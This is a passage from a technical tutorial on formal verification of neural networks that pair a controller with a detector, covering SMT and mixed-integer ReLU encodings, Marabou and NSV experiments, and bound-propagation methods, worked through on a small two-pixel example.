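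The box that bounds w in embedding space must be chosen as carefully as the map. Mangal and colleagues set its limits to the lowest and highest value of each coordinate among pictures that f assigns to the class. This box contains combinations of coordinates that no picture produces, and a new picture may fall outside it.

They found that the requirements held only in small regions, and traced many of the violations to noise in the box. Splitting the pictures into groups that activate similar neurons gave 11 smaller boxes for trucks and 10 for cars, with smaller violations overall. Three of these boxes satisfied every requirement, but each of the three contained only a single point.

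The safeNLP benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues include in the 2026 competition, has the same difficulty with text. It starts from sentences such as questions about whether a chatbot is human, generates variations that keep the meaning, and converts them into 30-dimensional vectors. For each sentence, the verifier checks the smallest box that contains the vectors of its variations. The box includes vectors that don't correspond to any sentence, and it may exclude rewordings that nobody generated.

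Even a perfect map would not guarantee that CLIP's concept of "wheels" corresponds to actual wheels. *If CLIP Could Talk* (2024) cites earlier findings that vision-language models often do not base their representation of a concept on visual attributes such as colour and shape. It also finds that different models prioritise different attributes for similar concepts. Replacing one vision-language model with another can therefore change the property being verified, even if the wording of the requirement stays the same.

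## Encoding for SMT and mixed-integer solvers

After settling the property and the input link, the engineer encodes the combined query for the solver as constraints on variables. SMT and mixed-integer encodings both give each neuron its own variable and write each weighted sum as a linear equation, but they express the two cases of a ReLU differently.

### The SMT formula

Xie and colleagues build the formula one neuron at a time. Each ReLU neuron gets one variable for the weighted sum it receives and another for its output. An equation defines the sum, and the two ReLU cases relate it to the output. The query combines these constraints for f and every g with the input region, the antecedent and the negated consequent. The two-pixel example needs six variables: the two pixels, the detector's sum s and ReLU output a, and the controller's sum t and ReLU output b.

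```
input region:        0 <= x1 <= 1
                     0 <= x2 <= 1

detector g:          s = x1 + x2 - 1
                     if s <= 0 then a = 0
                     if s > 0  then a = s

controller f:        t = 1 - 2*x2
                     if t <= 0 then b = 0
                     if t > 0  then b = t

antecedent:          a >= 0.6
negated consequent:  x1 + 0.5*x2 <= b
```

The detector's score is a − 0.6, so the detector fires when a ≥ 0.6. Both networks use the same x1 and x2, so no extra constraint is needed to link their inputs.

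Lemma 1 in the extended version of Xie and colleagues' paper shows that a network's formula describes the network exactly. If the input variables hold some picture, an assignment to the other variables satisfies the formula if and only if it gives every neuron the output that the network computes for that picture. The proof goes layer by layer, since the picture determines the sums in the first layer, these determine the first layer's outputs, and so on through the last layer.

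The lemma implies that f satisfies the property exactly when the negated condition is unsatisfiable, which is Theorem 1 with its misprint corrected. If some picture violates the property, the neuron values for that picture satisfy both the network formulas and the negated property, so the query has a solution. Conversely, any solution to the query must contain the real neuron values, so its input variables give a picture that violates the property.

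Xie and colleagues remark that the theorem also holds for several networks. This requires each network to have its own neuron variables. If a script used one variable for both a and b in the example, that variable would have to equal both ReLU outputs and be at least 0.6, which requires x1 + x2 ≥ 1.6 and x2 ≤ 0.2. No picture satisfies both inequalities, so the query would be unsat even for a controller whose brake output is always 0.

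Leaving the network formulas un-negated matters more for specialised solvers such as Planet, Reluplex and Marabou than for general SMT solvers such as Z3, which allow any combination of "and", "or" and "not". The specialised solvers can enforce b = ReLU(t), but they have no built-in constraint for "b differs from ReLU(t)". The combined query doesn't need that constraint, so all three can process it if they support the networks' layers.

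### How the solver reaches unsat

Marabou's basic loop, as Isac describes it, solves the linear constraints first and splits on a ReLU when the solution violates one. On the example, it could proceed like this:

1. The linear solver returns x = (0, 0), s = −1, a = 0.6, t = 1 and b = 1. This satisfies every linear constraint, but a should be 0, so Marabou splits on the detector's ReLU.
2. With the detector's ReLU inactive, a = 0 contradicts a ≥ 0.6. This branch is unsat.
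3. With it active, a = s, so x1 + x2 ≥ 1.6. The linear solver returns x = (0.6, 1), t = −1 and b = 1.1. Now b should be 0, so Marabou splits on the controller's ReLU.
4. With the controller's ReLU active, x2 is at most 0.5, but x1 + x2 ≥ 1.6 requires at least 0.6. This branch is unsat.
5. With it inactive, b = 0, so brake would have to be at most 0. It is at least 1.1, so this branch is unsat too.

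All three leaves of the tree are unsat, which proves the requirement.

Current versions of Marabou may not need to split at all. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a preprocessing pass that repeatedly propagates bounds through all the constraints and replaces a ReLU with a linear constraint when only one case remains possible. In the example, a ≥ 0.6 leaves only the active case for the detector, so s ≥ 0.6. Since neither pixel exceeds 1, both must be at least 0.6. Then t is at most −0.2, so the controller's ReLU is inactive and b = 0. But brake is at least 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9, which contradicts brake ≤ b.

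These deductions go from the detector's output back to the pixels and then forward into the controller. They are possible only because both networks are in one query. A larger detector will rarely give such a quick result, because its score usually combines many neurons and a threshold on the total doesn't fix any one of them.

### NSV and its experiments

When Xie and colleagues built the Neuro-Symbolic Verifier (NSV) in 2022, the standard version of Marabou did not accept queries with several networks. They made three changes:

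- They extended the input language to accept several networks and NESAL properties.
- They added bookkeeping that records which variables and constraints belong to which network.
- They extended the reporting so that a counterexample can contain inputs to several networks.

None of this required substantial changes to Marabou's core. The solver receives a larger set of constraints of the kind it already handles.

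They tested NSV on MNIST digits and on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which has 43 types of sign, of which they used the first ten. There were three properties:

- **P1:** if g recognises class c, f outputs c.
- **P2:** if the autoencoder g reproduces the picture with an error of at most ε and f chooses class c, f's confidence exceeds δ.
- **P3:** the outputs of f and g differ by at most ε.

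All the networks used ReLU and were very small. In the table, "3 × 10" means three hidden layers of ten neurons each.

| Property | Dataset | Inputs | Hidden neurons in f | Hidden neurons in g | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | MNIST | 784 | 3 × 10 | 3 × 10 | counterexamples, one timeout |
| P1 | GTSRB | 256 | 3 × 12 | 3 × 5 | all proved |
| P2 | MNIST | 196 | 1 × 10 | 1 × 10 | counterexamples |
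| P2 | GTSRB | 256 | 1 × 10 | 1 × 10 | counterexamples |
| P3 | MNIST | 784 | 3 × 20 | 3 × 20 | counterexamples |
| P3 | GTSRB | 256 | 3 × 35 | 3 × 35 | counterexamples |

P1 gave ten tasks per dataset, one for each class. P2 gave 200, one for each combination of ten values of ε between 0.05 and 0.14 and twenty values of δ between 1 and 20. P3 gave ten, one for each value of ε. Xie and colleagues ran these tasks with five sets of networks on both datasets, for a total of 5 × 2 × (10 + 200 + 10) = 2,200 tasks. Each task had a limit of 1,800 seconds on a 1.8 GHz Intel Core i5 with 8 GB of memory.

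NSV finished almost every task, but nearly all its answers were sat, meaning it had found a counterexample. The only proofs were the 50 for P1 on traffic signs. Xie and colleagues had not trained the networks to satisfy the properties, so the counterexamples did not surprise them.

The extended version of the paper attributes the 50 proofs to the low resolution of the traffic-sign pictures. In the conference version, Xie and colleagues also say they believe the property was "vacuously true" because the detector did not recognise its class. If a detector never fires, the antecedent is never true, and f satisfies the property whatever it outputs. Neither version reports a query that checks whether the detectors can fire. The study may therefore contain no proof that required a controller or classifier to behave in a particular way.

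The experiments also provide little information about scale. The largest pair of networks had 210 hidden neurons in total, and Xie and colleagues state that they were not interested in how well NSV handles large networks. A sat answer can also take much less computation than an unsat answer, because the solver can stop at the first counterexample, whereas a proof must rule out every branch. The experiments do show that an existing solver can process combined queries and find real disagreements between f and g.

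Xie and colleagues also removed the autoencoder from P2 and checked the remaining property on the MNIST networks with the original Marabou. That property is "if f chooses class c, its confidence exceeds δ". The counterexamples were often random noise, and none they inspected looked close to a real digit. The counterexamples they show with the autoencoder in the antecedent are much more recognisable.

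The autoencoder's small size helps to explain this. It has a single hidden layer of ten neurons, so ten numbers determine all 196 pixels of its output. A picture satisfies the antecedent only if each of its pixels is within ε of such an output, which is very unlikely for random noise. Digit-like counterexamples are useful for debugging a network because they show failures that might occur in use. But the comparison uses only a few selected pictures that the researchers judged by eye, and a picture that this autoencoder reproduces well may not look like a digit to people.

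### Several networks in Marabou today

Marabou no longer needs NSV's changes to handle several networks. Wu and colleagues write that a query can encode several networks, which users load through the Python interface and link by adding constraints between their input and output variables. One of their examples joins an image classifier to a generator that simulates a change in weather. They also cite Xie and colleagues' work as an application of Marabou.

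Support in the file formats is less clear. Marabou's *Issues* page still listed a proposal from October 2022 to extend the property format and parser to several networks in 2024. Isac's tutorial from July 2026 mentions the update to VNN-LIB 2.0, but its command-line examples combine one ONNX file with one VNN-LIB file. The Python interface is therefore safer for a query with separate networks. It also lets the engineer create the variables, equations and ReLU constraints by hand. The two-pixel example needs six variables, two equations, one inequality and two ReLUs.

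Marabou tries to recover the layer structure from the constraints, because its stronger bound analyses depend on it, and skips those analyses if it fails. Wu and colleagues report that the recovery succeeded on a chain of several copies of a robot controller and on a job scheduler whose constraints they wrote by hand. Anyone who puts f and g side by side should check that it succeeds there too, since a query that is slow because the analyses were skipped could look inherently hard.

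The activation functions in g also affect how hard the combined query is to decide. Marabou's complete search covers ReLU, max, sign, absolute value, leaky ReLU, rounding and clipping. For sigmoid, tanh, softmax and products of variables, it relies on approximations, which it can refine for sigmoid and tanh. A detector with sigmoid hidden layers can therefore make the query harder to decide even if f uses only ReLU.

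### A ReLU as four inequalities

A mixed-integer program consists of linear constraints, so the two cases of a ReLU need a different form. Let z be the input to a ReLU and y its output, and suppose z always lies between a negative bound L and a positive bound U. A binary variable d is 1 when the ReLU is active and 0 when it is inactive.

The output is never negative and never smaller than the input, so two inequalities hold in both cases:

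- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z

These still allow y to be too large. An active ReLU also needs y ≤ z, and an inactive one needs y ≤ 0. Each of these limits must apply in one case only, so each gets a term that makes it harmless in the other:

- y ≤ U·d
- y ≤ z − L·(1 − d)

When d = 1, the last inequality becomes y ≤ z. Together with y ≥ z, this gives y = z, so y ≥ 0 implies z ≥ 0. The third inequality becomes y ≤ U, which is true anyway. When d = 0, the third inequality becomes y ≤ 0. Together with y ≥ 0, this gives y = 0, so y ≥ z implies z ≤ 0. The last inequality becomes y ≤ z − L, which holds because z is at least L. At z = 0, both values of d are possible and both give y = 0.

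The four inequalities and the binary variable therefore reproduce the ReLU exactly. Only unstable ReLUs, those with L < 0 < U, need them. If L ≥ 0, the ReLU is always active and y = z is enough. If U ≤ 0, it is always inactive and y = 0 is enough.

### Where L and U come from

The simplest method is interval arithmetic. It minimizes a weighted sum by setting each input with a positive weight to its lower bound and each input with a negative weight to its upper bound, and maximizes the sum by doing the reverse. For the detector's sum, this gives a minimum of 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 and a maximum of 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The controller's sum has the same range, so L = −1 and U = 1 for both ReLUs.

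In deeper layers, interval arithmetic doesn't account for dependencies between neurons. Suppose a later neuron computed a + b. Each term can reach 1, so interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2. But no picture makes both terms large, because a is large only when the second pixel is bright and b only when it is dark. Maximising a + b as a linear program, with d1 and d2 relaxed to any value from 0 to 1, gives 1.5. Keeping d1 and d2 binary gives the exact maximum of 1.

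Tools have to choose between bounds that are quick to compute and tighter ones that take longer. Marabou offers seven methods of computing bounds, including interval arithmetic, linear bounds on each neuron, linear programming and mixed-integer programming. For the last two, Wu and colleagues cite Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake's *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2019). Optimising every neuron separately can take a long time, but each ReLU found to be stable removes a binary variable from the main problem.

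Bounds that are too narrow can produce a false proof. If an engineer set U = 0.5 for the detector, the constraint a ≤ 0.5·d1 would make a ≥ 0.6 impossible, and the query would have no solution for any controller. Overly wide bounds are safe but make the query harder to solve.

The encoding also needs a bounded input region, since otherwise L and U may be infinite. Xie and colleagues write P1 with the precondition "true", so a mixed-integer version would need limits on the pixel values. The SMT formula does not depend on L and U, although solvers run faster with these bounds.

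Conditions in the query can tighten the bounds further. In the preprocessing example, the condition a ≥ 0.6 lowers the upper bound on the controller's sum t from 1 to −0.2. The tighter bounds hold only under that condition, so reusing them in a query with a lower detector threshold could exclude real counterexamples.

### The example as a mixed-integer program

With L = −1 and U = 1, and with binary variables d1 for the detector and d2 for the controller, the complete program is:

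```
minimise   x1 + 0.5*x2 - b

subject to 0 <= x1 <= 1
           0 <= x2 <= 1

detector   a >= 0
           a >= x1 + x2 - 1
           a <= d1
           a <= x1 + x2 - d1
           a >= 0.6

controller b >= 0
           b >= 1 - 2*x2
           b <= d2
           b <= 2 - 2*x2 - d2

binary     d1, d2
```

The detector's fourth inequality is a ≤ (x1 + x2 − 1) + (1 − d1), which simplifies to the form shown. The controller's fourth inequality simplifies in the same way.

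This version minimises the margin and leaves out the negated consequent, margin ≤ 0. The constraint a ≥ 0.6 forces d1 = 1, which forces d2 = 0, and the minimum is again 1.1, at (0.6, 1). Adding the negated consequent would make the program infeasible, which corresponds to the answer unsat.

Minimising the margin shows how far the controller is from failing, which asking only for a solution does not. But the solver doesn't need the exact minimum to decide whether the controller can fail. It can stop with a proof once its lower bound on the margin is positive, or with a counterexample once it finds a valid point where the margin is zero or negative.

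Letting the binary variables d1 and d2 take any value between 0 and 1 relaxes the exact program to a linear program, which is much easier to solve.

Adding the two upper limits on a gives 2a ≤ x1 + x2, because d1 cancels. The condition a ≥ 0.6 therefore requires only x1 + x2 ≥ 1.2 instead of 1.6. In the same way, b can be as large as 1 − x2. The smallest possible margin is then the minimum of

x1 + 0.5·x2 − (1 − x2) = x1 + 1.5·x2 − 1

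over the part of the square where x1 + x2 ≥ 1.2. This minimum is 0.3, at (1, 0.2), with a = d1 = 0.6 and b = d2 = 0.8.

No real picture produces these values. At (1, 0.2), the real value of a is 0.2, so the detector doesn't fire and the real margin is 0.5. But the relaxation includes every real picture, and its minimum margin, 0.3, is still positive, so the linear program alone proves the requirement.

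This proof depends on tight bounds. The next table shows what happens when both ReLUs have the same interval [L, U] and it widens.

| L and U | Minimum with binaries | Minimum without binaries | Does the linear program prove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | 1.1 | 0.3 | yes |
| −2 and 2 | 1.1 | −1.3 | no |
| −10 and 10 | 1.1 | −5.5 | no |

Wider bounds never change the exact minimum, but they quickly make the linear program too loose to be useful, and the solver must then branch on the binary variables. Very large bounds can also cause numerical errors, because solvers accept values that are only close to 0 or 1. With U = 10,000, a solver could treat d = 0.00001 as 0, which would let an inactive ReLU output 0.1.

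Marabou can generate such a program automatically when compiled with the commercial optimiser Gurobi. In this mode, it first computes bounds, then passes the whole problem to Gurobi. Wu and colleagues added the mode because Gurobi and Marabou's own search tend to do well on different problems, so it is worth trying both on a difficult query.

### Shared inputs or copied inputs

The program above uses the same x1 and x2 in both networks. It could instead give the detector its own pixel variables, u1 and u2, and add the constraints u1 = x1 and u2 = x2. VNN-LIB 2.0 queries with separate network declarations have the second form.

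The two versions have the same solutions. Because the equalities are linear, they still hold in the relaxation without the binaries, so the relaxed minimum is 0.3 in both. Many solvers remove the copies before solving. Marabou's preprocessor, for instance, merges equal variables and records the old numbering so that it can report a counterexample for the original query.

Sharing is still the better choice when both networks read the same picture, because the result doesn't depend on the solver finding the equalities. It also avoids small numerical errors. A floating-point solver may accept u1 = x1 when the two values differ slightly, and a detector with large weights could magnify the difference.

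Gurobi's *onnx_model* module makes sharing straightforward. Its function `add_onnx_constr` adds an ONNX network to an existing program, using input variables that the user supplies. Two calls with the same variables put both networks on one picture, as in this pseudocode:

```
m = new Gurobi model
x = two variables between 0 and 1

F = add_onnx_constr(m, controller, x)
G = add_onnx_constr(m, detector, x)

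require  detector score in G >= 0
minimise brake - go in F
```

The module supports only simple feed-forward networks of dense layers and ReLUs. The controller therefore must be in its strictly layered form, with ReLU(x1) and ReLU(x2) carrying the pixels forward. A merged graph does not fit this description because it splits and then concatenates its branches, so the two networks should stay in separate files.

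### Violations with several alternatives

The example can fail in only one way, whereas "f does not output c" can happen in nine ways if f has ten classes. An engineer can put all nine cases into one query or write a separate query for each.

For SMT-based solvers, one query is easy to write. Marabou accepts a disjunction of linear cases as a constraint and splits on it during the search, much as it splits on a ReLU. Mixed-integer programs need a binary selector ej for each competing class j:

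- yj ≥ yc − Mj·(1 − ej) for each j
- the sum of the selectors is at least 1

When ej = 1, class j must score at least as high as c. When ej = 0, the inequality should have no effect, so Mj must be at least the largest possible value of yc − yj. As with U, setting Mj too small can exclude real counterexamples.

The selectors weaken the relaxation. Suppose the two-pixel controller has a third output, coast, which is always 0.5, and brake must exceed both go and coast. On every picture where the detector fires, brake exceeds go by at least 1.1 and coast by at least 0.6, so the requirement holds.

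With separate queries, the linear programs without binaries give minimum margins of 0.3 and 0.2. Both are positive, so they prove the requirement without any branching. In a single query, brake exceeds go by at most 1.5 and coast by at most 1, so the selector constraints are:

- go ≥ brake − 1.5·(1 − e1)
- coast ≥ brake − (1 − e2)
- e1 + e2 ≥ 1

If the binary variables are relaxed to continuous ones, this program has a solution at (1, 0.2), with e1 = 0.7 and e2 = 0.3. Brake is 1.1, go can be 0.8 and coast is 0.5, so both selector constraints hold even though brake exceeds both other outputs. The solver has to branch to rule this out. The relaxation is looser with nine competing classes, because each selector can be as low as 1/9, which leaves eight-ninths of Mj as slack.

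Separate queries can also run in parallel, and the first sat answer settles the property. But each query contains all of f and g, so the solver may repeat the same reasoning about the detector nine times. Incremental solving would let Marabou keep part of its work from one query to the next, but Wu and colleagues still listed it as a future plan in 2024. Separate queries are a sensible default for a small number of classes. A single query becomes more attractive when the detector is large and most of the search is spent finding where it fires.

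## Encoding for bound-propagation verifiers

Bound-propagation verifiers take a computation graph and compute bounds on its outputs. For a combined query, the natural input is the merged graph, in which f and g receive the same image. The requirement must then be encoded as an output of this graph, so that a lower bound on that output can prove that the requirement holds.

### Writing the property as one output

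At any given picture, the stop-sign requirement holds if the detector is silent or the margin is positive. The detector is silent when −g(x) > 0, so the requirement holds throughout the region exactly when

h(x) = max(−g(x), margin(x))

is positive everywhere. A point with h(x) ≤ 0 has g(x) ≥ 0 and a margin of at most 0, so it is a counterexample.

The engineer encodes larger properties the same way, first rewriting "if A then B" as "not A, or B", then replacing each "or" with a maximum and each "and" with a minimum. In the table, y1, y2 and so on are the class scores of a ten-class f.

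| Requirement | Output that must be positive |
|---|---|
| If g fires, f brakes | max(−g, margin) |
| If both detectors fire, f brakes | max(−g1, −g2, margin) |
| If at least one fires, f brakes | max(min(−g1, −g2), margin) |
| If g fires, f outputs class c | max(−g, the smallest of the nine margins) |
| If g fires, f outputs class 1, 2 or 3 | max(−g, max(y1, y2, y3) − max(y4, …, y10)) |

These operations can go at the end of the merged ONNX file as extra layers. For verifiers that lack a maximum operator, a ReLU can replace it, as in the preprocessing layers. The minimum can also be written with a ReLU, as min(p, q) = p − ReLU(p − q). The VNN-LIB query then needs only the input region and one assertion, `(<= Y_0 0.0)`.

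Agate's automatic merging produces a model of this kind. According to its entry in the competition report by Ladner and colleagues, the transformation resembles that of an older tool, DNNF, but puts all the subproblems into a single model. Agate's parser did not support strict inequalities at the time of submission, but that would not affect the two-pixel query, which contains only ≥ and ≤.

The property layers are exact, so they don't change the correct answer. They do affect how easily a verifier can prove it, because the bound on h depends on how the verifier combines its information about f and g.

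### Why intervals lose the shared input

Interval propagation applies the interval arithmetic of the previous section layer by layer. It is fast, needing about two operations for each operation in the network, but it does not track how values depend on each other. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024) gives a simple example: if x lies between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic puts x − x between −2 and 2, although it is always 0.

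In the two-pixel example, intervals give:

- −g between −0.4 and 0.6
- margin between −1 and 1.5

The lower bound on the maximum is therefore max(−0.4, −1) = −0.4, which proves nothing. The intervals are already the exact ranges from the first section, so computing them more precisely would not help. The method cannot express that the two lowest values come from different pictures.

### Carrying linear bounds back to the pixels

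Linear bound propagation replaces each ReLU with straight lines above and below it. For a ReLU with input z between L < 0 and U > 0, the upper line joins the two endpoints of the graph, so the output is at most U·(z − L)/(U − L). The lower line is αz, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. Both ReLUs in the example have L = −1 and U = 1, so the upper line is (z + 1)/2.

Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, extended this method from simple stacks of layers to any computation graph without loops. Their library, auto_LiRPA, is the basis of α,β-CROWN. In its backward mode, the algorithm starts at the output and works towards the input:

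1. It writes the output as a linear expression in the nodes that feed it.
2. It replaces a node in that expression with a linear bound in terms of the node's own inputs. For a lower bound on the output, a ReLU with a negative coefficient needs its upper line, and one with a positive coefficient needs its lower line.
3. If a node feeds several later nodes, the algorithm adds up all the coefficients that arrive there before going further back.
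4. When only input variables remain, it finds the expression's lowest value over the input region.

Step 3 makes the method suitable for combined queries. In the merged graph, both networks read the same input node, so their coefficients for each pixel are added there and can cancel. The library's forward mode also preserves the networks' shared dependence on the input, because it expresses every node's bounds in terms of that input.

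Applied to the two outputs of the example, the algorithm gives:

- margin ≥ x1 + 1.5·x2 − 1
- g ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 − 0.6

Over the square, the first expression is at least −1 and the second is at most 0.4, the same limits that the intervals gave. Linear bounds improve on intervals here only if the verifier combines the two expressions before computing the minimum.

### Subtracting a multiple of the detector's score

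One way to combine them is to choose a number β ≥ 0 and bound margin − β·g instead of the margin. Wherever the detector fires, g is at least 0, so subtracting β·g can only lower the value:

margin ≥ margin − β·g.

If the right-hand side is positive over the whole region, the margin must be positive wherever the detector fires. Where the detector does not fire, the right-hand side can exceed the margin, but the requirement does not apply to those pictures.

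With the two linear bounds, the expression becomes

margin − β·g ≥ (1 − β/2)·x1 + (1.5 − β/2)·x2 − 1 + 0.6·β.

Each pixel lies between 0 and 1, so setting pixels with positive coefficients to 0 and those with negative coefficients to 1 gives the lowest value.

| β | Linear lower bound | Lowest value on the square | Proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x1 + 1.5·x2 − 1 | −1 | no |
| 2 | 0.5·x2 + 0.2 | 0.2 | yes |
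| 3 | −0.5·x1 + 0.8 | 0.3 | yes |
| 4 | −x1 − 0.5·x2 + 1.4 | −0.1 | no |

The calculation proves the requirement for any β between about 1.67 and 3.75. At β = 0, it leaves out the detector. At β = 4, it gives the detector too much weight, and the result is negative at (1, 1) even though the real margin there is 1.5.

The contributions at β = 3 show where the two networks meet:

| Source | Coefficient of x1 | Coefficient of x2 | Constant |
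|---|---|---|---|
| brake | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| go | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| detector, times −3 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 1.8 |
| Total | −0.5 | 0 | 0.8 |

The best result over β, 0.3, equals the minimum of the relaxed linear program in the previous section. That program minimises x1 + 1.5·x2 − 1 over the pictures where the relaxed detector can fire, those with x1 + x2 ≥ 1.2. The number β is the multiplier for that constraint, so the two values are equal by linear-programming duality.

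*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) proves this equality for any linear bound over a box with one linear constraint. The method doesn't need a general solver, because the best β is either 0 or a value at which some input's coefficient becomes zero. In the example, a coefficient becomes zero at β = 2 and at β = 3.

They also point out that the problem is equivalent to a knapsack problem with divisible items. In this example, the detector needs a total brightness of 1.2. Each unit of brightness adds 1 to the margin in x1 and 1.5 in x2, so the smallest margin comes from using all of x1 and 0.2 of x2. These add 1.3, and subtracting the constant 1 leaves a margin of 0.3.

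### How the maximum layer finds β

A weighted average of two numbers never exceeds the larger one, so for every β ≥ 0,

max(−g, margin) ≥ (β·(−g) + margin)/(1 + β).

The numerator is margin − β·g. With β = 3, −g has a weight of ¾ in the average and the margin has a weight of ¼, so the lower bound on h is 0.3/4 = 0.075. This is far below the true minimum, about 0.43, but the bound only needs to be positive.

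A verifier can find this average without any special treatment of antecedents. If the property layer computes h as margin + ReLU(−g − margin), the new ReLU is unstable and its lower line has slope α. Substituting that line gives

h ≥ (1 − α)·margin + α·(−g),

which is the weighted average with α = β/(1 + β). The best slope in the example is therefore 0.75. A tool that fixes the slope at 0 gets a bound of −1, and one that fixes it at 1 gets −0.4. α,β-CROWN adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent, so it can discover a suitable weight while it tightens the bound. With tools that use fixed slopes, the same property layer may be of little help.

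An engineer can also put β into the model by hand, as a final linear layer with weights 1, −1 and −β on brake, go and the detector's score. Then even a verifier that accepts only "this output is positive" can use the antecedent. But this encoding is no longer exact. With β = 4, the new output is negative at (1, 1) even though the original requirement holds there, so a complete verifier would report a counterexample. A proof is still valid for any β ≥ 0, but the engineer has to check any counterexample against the original property.

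A fixed β is also a problem when there are several margins, because a value that suits one can be wrong for another. If the controller has the third output from the previous section, coast, which is always 0.5, the best β for brake − coast is 2, which gives a bound of 0.2. At β = 3, that bound falls to −0.2. It is safer to keep the margins as separate outputs and let the verifier choose a multiplier for each. A minimum layer would also prove this example, again with a bound of 0.2, but for ten classes it adds eight ReLUs whose upper lines can loosen the bound.

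**Separate inputs.** All of this relies on f and g sharing an input node. If a tool loads a VNN-LIB 2.0 query with separate declarations and treats Xf and Xg as independent boxes when computing bounds, the coefficients in the last table belong to four different variables and cannot cancel. The lowest value becomes −1 − 0.4·β, so β = 3 gives −2.2 and no positive β improves on β = 0. The tool has to substitute one input for the other, or use the equalities as constraints with their own multipliers.

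### Zonotopes over several networks

PyRAT can maintain the connection between networks with *zonotopes*, which describe every value as a sum of shared *noise symbols*, each between −1 and 1. The two pixels become

x1 = 0.5 + 0.5·ε1 and x2 = 0.5 + 0.5·ε2.

Weighted sums need no approximation in this form, because the coefficients of each symbol simply add up. An unstable ReLU does need one, and it introduces a new symbol for the error. With the usual approximation, the example gives:

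- g = −0.35 + 0.25·ε1 + 0.25·ε2 + 0.25·ε3
- margin = 0.5 + 0.5·ε1 + 0.75·ε2 − 0.25·ε4

Here ε3 comes from the detector's ReLU and ε4 from the controller's. Subtracting 3·g from the margin cancels ε2 and leaves

1.55 − 0.25·ε1 − 0.75·ε3 − 0.25·ε4,

which is at least 0.3, as before. As with linear bounds, reading off separate limits for g and the margin would discard the connection.

For the 2026 competition, PyRAT added support for VNN-LIB 2.0 queries with several inputs and networks. Its team says its "relational zonotopic domains" make it possible to handle the relations between them. The entry doesn't explain how, but a natural way to encode an equality such as Xf = Xg is to give both inputs the same noise symbols. A resized or averaged input can likewise reuse the symbols of the original image. Lemesle and colleagues also list zonotopes paired with inequality constraints among PyRAT's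 methods, and an antecedent such as g ≥ 0 is such a constraint.

Sharing input symbols helps less with two copies of the same network, because each copy's ReLUs introduce their own error symbols. If a second copy of the detector reads the same picture, the computed difference between the two ReLU outputs is 0.25·ε3 − 0.25·ε5, which ranges from −0.5 to 0.5 even though the outputs are always equal.

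Differential verification deals with this by tracking the difference itself through the layers. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) gives an example with two identical networks, where the differential zonotope proves that their difference is exactly 0 and the separate zonotopes do not. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) applies the idea to checking that two networks are equivalent. The method needs networks with the same structure, so it suits queries marked `equal-to` or `isomorphic-to` but not queries that pair a detector with a controller.

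### What verifiers do with the antecedent

Without a property layer, the verifier receives two output conditions, g ≥ 0 and margin ≤ 0, which a counterexample must satisfy together. The simplest method bounds each output separately. If the bounds show that g is always negative or the margin is always positive, the query is unsat. Otherwise, the verifier splits the problem and tries again. This method effectively ignores the antecedent, g ≥ 0, when it bounds the margin. Zhou and colleagues describe this as typical of verifiers that split the input region, which use the final linear bounds to decide whether a part is finished and then discard them.

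The alternative is to use the antecedent as an *output constraint*, which restricts the pictures that matter while the tool is still computing bounds. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix et al., 2023) presents such a method, INVPROP. It gives each output constraint a multiplier γ ≥ 0, which plays the role of β in the example. With γ = 0, INVPROP reduces to ordinary bound propagation.

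INVPROP can use the output constraint to tighten bounds on any neuron or input, not just the final margin. In a combined query, a constraint on g's output can therefore tighten bounds inside f. Ordinary bound propagation computes each layer's bounds only from earlier layers, so g never affects the bounds on f's hidden neurons. With an output constraint, a layer's bounds also depend on later layers, so one pass is no longer enough.

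In the two-pixel example, the detector can fire only if the upper bound on g is at least 0, which initially requires x1 + x2 ≥ 1.2. Neither pixel exceeds 1, so each must be at least 0.2. These lower limits narrow the input intervals of both ReLUs and bring their upper lines closer to the true functions, so repeating the calculation excludes more pictures.

| Round | Each pixel is at least | Detector can fire only if x1 + x2 is at least | Lower bound on the margin |
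|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.36 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 1.488 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.488 | 1.590 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 0.590 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

By round 4, the detector's ReLU is always active and the controller's is always inactive, so the bounds are exact and the verifier has reached the true minimum without splitting. Kotha and colleagues saw a similar effect on a larger scale. In one control problem, repeated tightening shrank the bounds of a hidden layer by two orders of magnitude and the volume of the estimated input region by four orders of magnitude.

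The negated consequent can also act as a constraint, because a counterexample needs a margin of at most 0. In round 0, this requires x1 + 1.5·x2 ≤ 1. No picture in the square satisfies both this and x1 + x2 ≥ 1.2, so no counterexample exists and the query is unsat.

Kotha and colleagues tested this second use on ordinary robustness queries. On four MNIST networks with 50 images each, adding INVPROP to α,β-CROWN raised the number of proofs from 149 to 154. They also tried an object-detection network with 167,000 neurons, on 116 queries that the original tool could not prove immediately. The number of proofs rose from 48 to 54.

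They consider that benchmark a good fit because its violations are conjunctions, so every condition can be used as a constraint. "f does not output c" is a disjunction, so the method is better suited to a separate query for each competing class, and the antecedent can help in each query.

The drawback is that refining every hidden layer this way takes time quadratic in the network's depth, whereas ordinary bound propagation takes linear time. For the object-detection network, Kotha and colleagues applied the constraint only to the last two hidden layers. In a combined query, tightening a neuron in f also requires propagating bounds through g, so a large detector makes each such step slower.

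Zhou and colleagues' clipping method reduces this computation by reusing linear bounds the verifier has already computed. *Relaxed clipping* shrinks the box of allowed inputs, as in the second column of the table above, and re-evaluates the stored bounds on the smaller box. *Complete clipping* applies the constraints directly to the bounds of selected neurons, which gives tighter bounds but is slower. With several constraints, it adjusts their multipliers one at a time. An autoencoder antecedent for a 196-pixel picture would have 392 multipliers, one for each inequality, and any non-negative values would give a sound bound.

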